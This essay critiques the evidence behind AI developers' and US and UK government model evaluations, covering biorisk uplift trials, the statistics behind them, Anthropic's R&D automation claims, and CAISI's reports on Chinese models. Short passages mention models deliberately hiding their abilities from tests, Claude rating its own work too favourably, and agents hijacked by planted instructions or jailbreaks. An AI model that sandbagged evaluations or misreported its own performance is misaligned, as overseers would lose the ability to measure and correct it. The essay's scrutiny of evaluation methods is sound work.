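Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety work, found all of these faults in reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he criticized the numbers less than the companies' failure to explain how those numbers supported their conclusions.

OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It tested its o3 model on four sets of questions about biology and troubleshooting. The model did well on one set and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its danger threshold. It didn't explain why, or say what score would have changed that judgment.

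Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making such weapons. That description would also fit a model that helped with most of the stages most of the time. Google DeepMind supported the claim with results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison and no threshold.

Stein-Perlman's example from Anthropic concerns elicitation, or drawing out a model's ability. On some research-engineering tasks designed by METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 and the version before it scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, but METR had already got 0.51 from that earlier version. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain the difference, and Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic had done a worse job of elicitation. This mattered because, as he wrote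 in a companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic claimed to have shown that the model couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

He admitted that he had picked his examples of poor elicitation by hand, because the companies disclosed too little for a systematic study. The examples show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are. In one, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

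Some readers who replied to Stein-Perlman thought he was too gentle. One claimed to have found previously unknown vulnerabilities with Claude Sonnet 4, and attributed low scores on hacking tests to the testers' lack of skill. The best defence of the companies was that the tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so models look more able in tests than they are in real work. If so, a company can reasonably set its thresholds high, and weak elicitation matters less. But the companies could have made this argument themselves, and the reader who offered it agreed that Anthropic's failure to explain its reasoning was a problem.

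### OpenAI's biology study

Measuring uplift in human volunteers avoids some of the guesswork. An early example is OpenAI's study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

The researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Expert graders who didn't know which people had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

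With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, while the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. It's hard to know why the biologists gained more, because they had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, but that result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who runs 20 tests at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look significant by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, or 50 combinations. If it corrected for all 50, a significant gain had to be so large that luck alone would produce it less than once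 in 1,000 tries.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only that measure and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that the correction had hidden a real effect.

The footnote doesn't prove Marcus right, because an uncorrected result means very little if a researcher measures 50 things and afterwards picks the one that came out best. But total accuracy was not an obscure measure to pick, and Marcus was right that the correction suits safety testing badly, because it prevents false alarms but makes real dangers easier to miss. OpenAI made the same point in the study, saying that missing a danger could be much worse than a false alarm. The company could have avoided the argument by naming one main outcome in advance.

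OpenAI's summary of the study was a bigger problem than the correction. OpenAI described the study as showing that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought might overstate the results. "At most" sets an upper limit, and a study with about 25 people in each group can't set a very tight one. If the biologists' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from roughly 0 to 1.7 points, so the true gain could be almost twice the measured one.

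OpenAI made a broader claim on social media. In a post quoted by Silicon Republic, it said that "current models" turned out to be, at most, mildly useful for this kind of misuse, although it had tested only GPT-4.

OpenAI was more candid in the study than in the publicity. It acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects, and it interpreted the results as a sign that the special version of GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. The discussion section is therefore more worrying than the summary.

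### What a trial of 153 novices could rule out

OpenAI's volunteers only wrote answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

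The study's one preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result alone doesn't establish that AI fails to help novices or that it hinders them.

These numbers can't support either conclusion. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut novices' chance of finishing to about a quarter, or more than doubled it. As in the invented example of the forty volunteers, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect. So few people finished that the trial was too small to tell. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change.

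Other results in the same trial favoured AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The researchers then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than if they had planned it in advance. It's still a better guide to the size of the effect than the planned analysis, because it uses far more of the data.

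A developer that wants to reassure people should therefore decide before the trial how much uplift it would tolerate, then check whether the top of the interval falls below that limit. The combined estimate's interval stops at 2.62, so it would have passed if the limit had been a tripling of success, but failed if the limit had been a doubling. Nobody had set a limit, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices is meaningful. Stein-Perlman complained about this missing threshold, which a better experiment can't supply.

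The money came from the Frontier Model Forum (the industry body), the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and Sentinel Bio, which makes grants to reduce biological risks. The Forum's members would benefit from a reassuring result, while Sentinel Bio's work looks more urgent if the danger is large. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, and funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also thanked staff at six AI companies for help with the design and operations.

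Despite this much industry involvement, there is little sign that it biased the findings. The assessors didn't know who had used AI, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they found out. The trial's low power doesn't seem to have been engineered for the sponsors' benefit either. The researchers had expected success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the forecasters they surveyed separately were also far too optimistic. The sponsors' interests matter more for how people use the result. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. A company that cites the trial in late 2026 as evidence that its newest model is safe would be ignoring both the age of the models tested and that warning.

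### Have the 2026 system cards fixed the faults?

Progress on disclosure has been uneven. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the assessors' conflicts of interest and their level of access to the model. Later that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent reports with a proposed reporting standard and still found areas where developers disclosed little.

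To show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development, Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. But by February 2026 the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer reveal its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

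Even a unanimous answer from 16 randomly chosen employees would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. These 16 also worked for a company that wanted to sell the model, and people may underrate a machine when asked whether it could replace their colleagues. But they knew what the job involved, and benchmarks measure that poorly. Their opinion is therefore evidence, though a sponsor's interest can affect an opinion much more easily than a test score.

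Better tests may not solve this, because models may have begun to recognise them. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published an argument that assessments of models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, are less reliable than system cards suggest. One reason is that a model might deliberately hide its abilities, which more careful testing would not prevent.

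Anthropic made clear what its conclusion was based on, an improvement on the 2025 reports, where Stein-Perlman often couldn't work this out. But the evidence itself has arguably weakened, because the models have become too capable for the tests.

### How much of its own research does Claude do?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It also said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, which seems to point in the opposite direction.

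The 26% comes from a new measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, some nested inside others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. People had some involvement in every area measured.

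Having Claude rate Claude is a weakness, since a model might overlook its own shortcomings or rate itself too favorably. Anthropic could check this fairly cheaply by asking people to rate a sample of the same tasks. But rater bias could explain most of the rise from under 1% to 26% only if it were large and had changed a lot since February.

The index measures how much of the work AI does, whereas the doubling test concerns how much faster the work goes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats these as separate things to track. Claude's 26% share is consistent with a doubling in speed or with much less. If a project used to take 100 hours, and Claude's share now takes no time while the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 74 hours and goes only 1.35 times as fast. But Anthropic also said that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, which leaves about 64 hours that people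 and Claude do together. If that work goes 1.6 times as fast, it takes 40 hours. With the 10 hours that people still do with little help from AI, the project takes 50 hours and goes twice as fast.

The amount of code a developer produces is also a poor guide to how fast its models are improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Nobody claims that its models were improving eight times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that people now struggled to review all the code Claude produced, so the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it.

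The two September statements are therefore compatible, but METR's findings in November cast doubt on the second. After an 11-week review of internal data, conducted at Anthropic's invitation, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

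This doesn't quite contradict Anthropic. If AI made the work 1.5 times as fast and other improvements made it 1.33 times as fast, total progress would double without AI having doubled it. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade automatically, and its staff disagreed about some of the findings. Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes the estimate harder to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

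Still, METR's estimate shows that "no sustained doubling due to AI" is not very reassuring. An acceleration counts as sustained only after it has lasted for a while, so the test will detect one late. The test also requires the company to work out how much of the acceleration AI caused, and McCandlish himself wrote that this is hard to say. When a danger threshold depends on proving a cause that nobody can measure well, uncertainty about the cause leaves the model classified as below the threshold.

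Each statement could serve Anthropic's interests. The 26% figure advertises Claude to customers and investors, at a time when the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever. It also supports the case for regulation in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which argues that automated research could amplify other dangers and that governments need to do more. The finding of no doubling reassures regulators and avoids the consequences of crossing a threshold. In June, with no threshold at issue, the company had sounded less cautious, writing in *When AI builds itself* that even a conservative reading of its evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". This doesn't contradict the finding either, because an acceleration can compound for some time before it reaches a doubling, but someone who read only one of the documents would get a very different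 impression from someone who read only the other.

### When a developer rewrites its own standard

Anthropic judges its models against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote and first published in 2023. In the policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a February 2026 rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and on regular risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed.

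Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act. The argument about competitors is serious, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was consistent with it in September when he asked the whole industry to slow down together. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It gave up the commitment when stopping had become very expensive, and a commitment to stop is useful only if it holds in that situation.

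The rewrite also makes "We comply with our policy" a weaker reassurance than it was in 2025. The company made the change openly, so readers who know about it can allow for it.

One benefit of the new policy may be more honest assessments. Under the old policy, an employee who concluded that the safeguards were inadequate could have halted the company's main business, which is a strong reason to find them adequate. Under the new one, an alarming conclusion would disrupt the business less, so staff may find it easier to write one down. Anthropic's promised report on where it stands against the policy should make it clearer whether they do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that McCandlish, who announced the report, is also the company's responsible scaling officer. It would be useful to compare the report with the old policy.

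## Do government evaluations favour their government's aims?

Governments can want a particular result when they test AI models, even though they don't sell them. The clearest case is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because its official duties include promoting American AI as well as measuring it. Britain's equivalent, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), instead depends on the goodwill of the mostly American companies whose models it tests.

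### What the US government asks CAISI to do

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, lists the centre's duties as of November 2026. Most are typical of a testing body. The centre helps write security guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

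The centre also has to represent US interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and working with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Its reports therefore reach foreign regulators from a body that has been told to oppose some of their regulations.

CAISI has to assess the capabilities of both American and foreign models, but it has to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" only in adversaries' systems. This difference is reasonable because a rival state has a motive to plant a backdoor. But CAISI could carry out all its instructions without discovering that an American model had a political slant, because they don't require it to check for one.

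An official who wants American dominance is likely to prefer tests that make Chinese models look weak, expensive and unsafe. Readers can check this prediction against CAISI's reports. But officials who want tighter export controls or a bigger budget gain when China looks close behind, much as the US Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles.

### What changed with the names

The centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same, with the centre still testing models for weaknesses and dealing with industry on the government's behalf.

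The second renaming followed an order that President Trump signed in September 2026, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that scientists use the term for AI that surpasses people at every conceivable task. But according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order defines it as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

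The duties barely changed this time either. SSTI, an organisation that follows US innovation policy, reproduced the list from the June 2025 announcement, and it matches the 2026 page nearly word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI". But the new name is itself a form of framing, because a body that exists to measure how capable AI systems are now describes them all as superintelligent before it has tested any.

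NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which it had launched in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National reported in *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) that the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, though its six task groups would still work on measurement and evaluation.

Names are weak evidence of bias. CAISI's reports are better evidence, and two of them, seven months apart, cover models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

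### The DeepSeek report of September 2025

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks, along with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The results came out on 30 September 2025 with a press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It announced that:

- the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking;
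- one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance;
- software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work;
- with a common trick for getting around safety training, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models;
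- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick went further in his statement, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

Some of the scores support him. In December, CAISI (2025) listed results for the same models in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, the best American model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%. On Cybench, another hacking test, the scores were 73.5% and 40.0%.

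Other scores don't support the description "trailing far behind". On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1 was 1.2 points behind the best American model. It beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests, by 4 points on one and 11 on the other. It also beat gpt-oss, the only downloadable American model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks. By these scores, the Chinese model was usually better for a buyer who needed a downloadable model for anything except hacking. The description is true only if V3.1 is compared with the best American model on each test and the tests with large gaps matter most.

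The press release also overstated the cost result. Its heading claimed that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the evidence covered only one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini. The release also gave the 12-fold ratio for hijacked agents without the underlying rates. A company might tolerate an increase from 1% to 12% but not one from 8% to 96%, though both are 12-fold.

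### Does Eric Hartford's critique hold up?

The angriest response was *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025), which called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Eric Hartford makes AI models with the usual refusals removed. He acknowledged that he has a stake too, because his work depends on developers continuing to publish their models.

He mainly argued that CAISI had conflated two ways of using DeepSeek. Someone who uses the company's app sends data to servers in China, but someone who downloads the model and runs it privately sends nothing. He invited readers to run the model with a network monitor open and watch "exactly zero packets" leave the machine.

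That would be a good test for spyware, but CAISI hadn't reported any. Its security findings were about models that follow an attacker's instructions. An agent that follows instructions in a malicious email can hand over its owner's passwords as easily from a private machine as from a server in China. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, not DeepSeek's online service, so its results apply to the users Hartford said were safe. He was right that the report contained no evidence of a backdoor, which was a necessary correction for people who had read it as proof of Chinese spying.

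His other objections vary in quality:

| Hartford's objection | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models | Wrong about gpt-oss, which is open. Right that Llama and Mistral, two well-known families, were missing |
| CAISI gave no method for its claim about cost per token | The claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance, not the price per token. A model with cheap tokens can be expensive if it uses a lot of them |
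| Nobody can verify secret benchmarks | Right about the private ones, but many of the tests were public |
| CAISI didn't test American models for American bias | Right, and its official duties don't ask it to |
| CAISI didn't test early American models such as GPT-3 | True but unimportant, since nobody choosing a model in 2025 was considering GPT-3 |
| DeepSeek was only "slightly worse on certain benchmarks" | True of general knowledge, but not of hacking, where the gaps were 30 points or more |

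The last row shows that Hartford took a mixed set of results and described only those that suited him, which is what he accused the government of doing.

He made a stronger point when he asked readers to imagine China publishing a similar report on Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta. He said Americans would call it protectionism, and many surely would. Reversing the countries is a useful way to test the wording, because a phrase such as "adversary AI", which Lutnick used, sounds much less like a technical description when someone else applies it to your own country's products. But it doesn't test whether the 94% figure is correct.

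Hartford's evidence therefore shows that the press release exaggerated and served an openly stated policy, but not that CAISI rigged a test or invented a number. He had no basis for accusing the government of lying.

### The DeepSeek report of May 2026

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. It reads very differently from the earlier evaluation, with no statement from Lutnick and no description of anyone as an adversary.

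| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| American models | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| Tests | 19 benchmarks, covering capability, security and political content | 9 benchmarks, covering capability only |
| Capability | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark | About 8 months behind the US frontier |
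| Cost | GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper on average | V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Official wording | "American AI dominates" | "the most capable PRC AI model evaluated by CAISI to date" |

The finding on cost reverses one that the Commerce Department had publicised. V4 ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. In its heading, CAISI called V4 more cost efficient than "other models of similar capability", though it had compared V4 with only one American model. CAISI had also generalised from one model in 2025, but this time doing so favoured the Chinese company, so the pattern looks more like careless writing than a policy.

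CAISI also tried to get V4's best performance. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, to check that it had set the model up properly. An evaluator who wanted a low score could have skipped both steps without anyone noticing.

### How CAISI combines the scores

The estimate of 8 months comes from a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. If some students sit an easy paper and others a hard one, their marks aren't comparable until someone works out how hard each question was. *Item response theory* estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each task has just one parameter, its difficulty:

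P(model solves task) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) are then e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so that ratio is the same for every task.

CAISI converts ability into points and sets the scale so that 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, a gap of 460:

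3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 thus has about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the multiple somewhere between 10 and 16 if the errors are independent. (In a report that July, CAISI described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase. This would make the multiple 14, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.)

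How much difference 12.5 times the odds makes depends on how often V4 already succeeds, and it is often less than it sounds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, a big difference. But if V4 already succeeds 96% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.7% of the time, and few users would notice.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, and V4's results don't fit that assumption well. V4 solved 74% of the questions in FrontierScience, a science benchmark. If the questions were all equally hard, giving GPT-5.5 12.5 times V4's odds of solving each one would predict a score of 97%, but it scored 79%. Some of the discrepancy arises because the questions differ in difficulty, and both models tend to solve the very easy ones and fail the very hard ones. The rest is probably because V4's ability varies by subject.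 It is close to GPT-5.5 in science and far behind in hacking, so the estimate of 8 months averages very different gaps.

### Do CAISI's own tests favour American models?

Three of the nine benchmarks account for most of V4's deficit. CAISI built two of those three, which is consistent with the suspicion that its evaluation favours the government's aims.

| Benchmark | Subject | Who built it | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap in points |
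|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | CAISI | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software | CAISI | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | ARC Prize | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | OpenAI | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Academics | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Science | OpenAI | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | CAISI | 100% | 97% | 3 |
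| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | CAISI | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | CAISI | 96% | 96% | 0 |

The results by benchmark weaken the suspicion that CAISI rigged its tests against V4. CAISI also built the three mathematics tests, where V4 did best. The average gap is 16 points on CAISI's five benchmarks and 13 on the four built by others, and that difference is weak evidence of rigging. V4 did almost as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which a non-profit foundation built, as on CAISI's two hard tests.

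A better explanation is that the hard tests are harder to prepare for. Companies can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions that resemble well-known public benchmarks. PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, has never been public, and ARC Prize shares the ARC-AGI-2 questions with very few people. The easy tests also can't show much of a gap, since two models that both score above 95% are less than five percentage points apart.

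But because PortBench is secret, nobody outside CAISI can run it to check whether its tasks suit American models for some technical reason, such as a format that OpenAI's models have seen more often. CAISI promised a detailed description of it in May. That would help, as would letting a neutral laboratory run the test. The objection applies less to the biggest gap, which is on CTF-Archive, because CAISI lists that benchmark as public. However, V4's score on CTF-Archive is an estimate from a sample of the tasks, so the test is worth repeating independently.

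CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". This guards against cherry-picking. With nine scores to choose from, CAISI could have reported only the top three rows of the table and claimed that V4 was far behind, or DeepSeek could have reported only the bottom six and claimed a near tie. Choosing in advance doesn't help if the evaluators already know what their rivals' models are bad at, and CAISI published no dated list that would let outsiders confirm its claim. One of its charts also shows only the benchmarks from its set on which V4 lagged, next to a chart of the ones DeepSeek had chosen to report. The overall estimate includes all the tests, but readers who look only at the charts will get a harsher impression of V4.

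V4's result also depends on how the subjects are weighted. CAISI weights all five equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles, with one benchmark each, count for 40% of the result. Someone who cares about security would call that sensible, but a company that wants help with chemistry would find V4 much less than 8 months behind the American models.

### How many months behind is China?

Several estimates of the gap were in circulation in 2026, and they differ by a factor of four.

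| Who measured it | What they compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, as CAISI interpreted its data | V4 Pro and American models, on benchmarks DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and the US frontier, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the US model it most resembled | About 6 months overall, 4 for hacking |

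(The July figures are the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the matching American model.)

Most of these estimates measure different things, so the differences between them don't by themselves show that American bias raised the highest estimate or that Chinese bias lowered the lowest. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. This makes little difference in practice, because the highest-scoring open models in its data come from Chinese companies. Epoch's averaging over several models and months and its own mix of benchmarks matter more.

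Converting scores to months can by itself double an estimate of how far a model lags. Epoch found that open models were on average 8 points behind on its index, and called this a lag of four months. It also noted that 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6 points. That was a little above GPT-5, which was eight months older, and a little below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. An analyst could put its lag at eight months by counting from the American model it had overtaken, or at five by counting from the one it had yet to catch. Neither figure is dishonest. They differ because the best American score rises in jumps, when a company releases a new model, and an analyst can count from either side of a jump.

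Only DeepSeek and CAISI assessed the same model, so bias would be easiest to see by comparing their results. They seem to agree about the scores, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the one test it used as a check, but they disagree about which tests should count. DeepSeek chose the tests in its report and stood to gain from a small gap. CAISI's set included harder tests that V4's developers couldn't have trained it on, which is a good reason to put more trust in its estimate of an 8-month gap. That estimate may not apply to Chinese AI in general, though, since CAISI's later results suggest a smaller gap for a different company's model.

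### The reports on Kimi and GLM

CAISI's other reports on Chinese models provide another test of the prediction that CAISI will make those models look bad. The reports contain a fair number of findings that the Commerce Department can't have wanted.

In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI concluded that the model lagged behind leading American models but was the best yet from China and had improved on the previous best open-weight models. The table supports this, since Kimi beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks. CAISI also found that the model followed about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. This finding is much less useful for warning American customers than the claim about propaganda in the first DeepSeek report.

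Some of the wording was grudging. CAISI called Kimi "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Kimi did no better on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench it scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%, a 14-point gain that a company announcing the model would not call modest.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, and none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it. Since GLM-5.2 is both Chinese and open-weight, this result shows that the weakness to known attacks belonged to particular models. It undermines both Lutnick's general warning about foreign AI and Hartford's defence of DeepSeek, that open models are simply less secure than closed ones.

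CAISI again tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. But it rejected Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability was between that of two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. But the American models ran with all the protections their companies add for the public, including separate programs that block dangerous requests, while the Chinese models ran with nothing added. CAISI explained that this is how each would run if customers hosted the open models themselves. The comparison is fair for judging danger, since a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but not for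 judging whose engineers train safer models. A politician could easily quote it for that second purpose.

In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was well behind the best American models. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. But it completed UK AISI's simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in one of ten attempts, only three months after Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to do so.

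The joint report includes both results, although a government could have reported only the first to reassure people about America's lead, or opened with the second to frighten them about China. It also states that the simulated network had no defenders and a deliberately included way in. Britain's involvement is a modest check on American spin, since British officials have no orders to secure American dominance.

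The prediction fits the September 2025 report fairly well and the later ones badly. The first report's numbers may have been sound, but the press release and Lutnick's statement leaned heavily towards American policy. The later reports give Chinese developers credit where the scores support it. Five reports are too few to show why this changed. The staff may have become more careful, or politicians may have lost interest in the reports.

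### Who decides what CAISI publishes?

By mid-2026 the White House was tightening its control over the centre. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cited anonymous sources who said that officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models, still came out in July, so the ban either had exceptions or was temporarily lifted.

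Every CAISI assessment described above evaluated a Chinese model and used American models for comparison. This has an innocent explanation, because the president's AI plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and its tests of unreleased American models involve trade secrets. Still, readers learn much more from their government about the flaws of Chinese AI than about those of American AI, even if every report is accurate. Checking CAISI's numbers wouldn't reveal this selective reporting.

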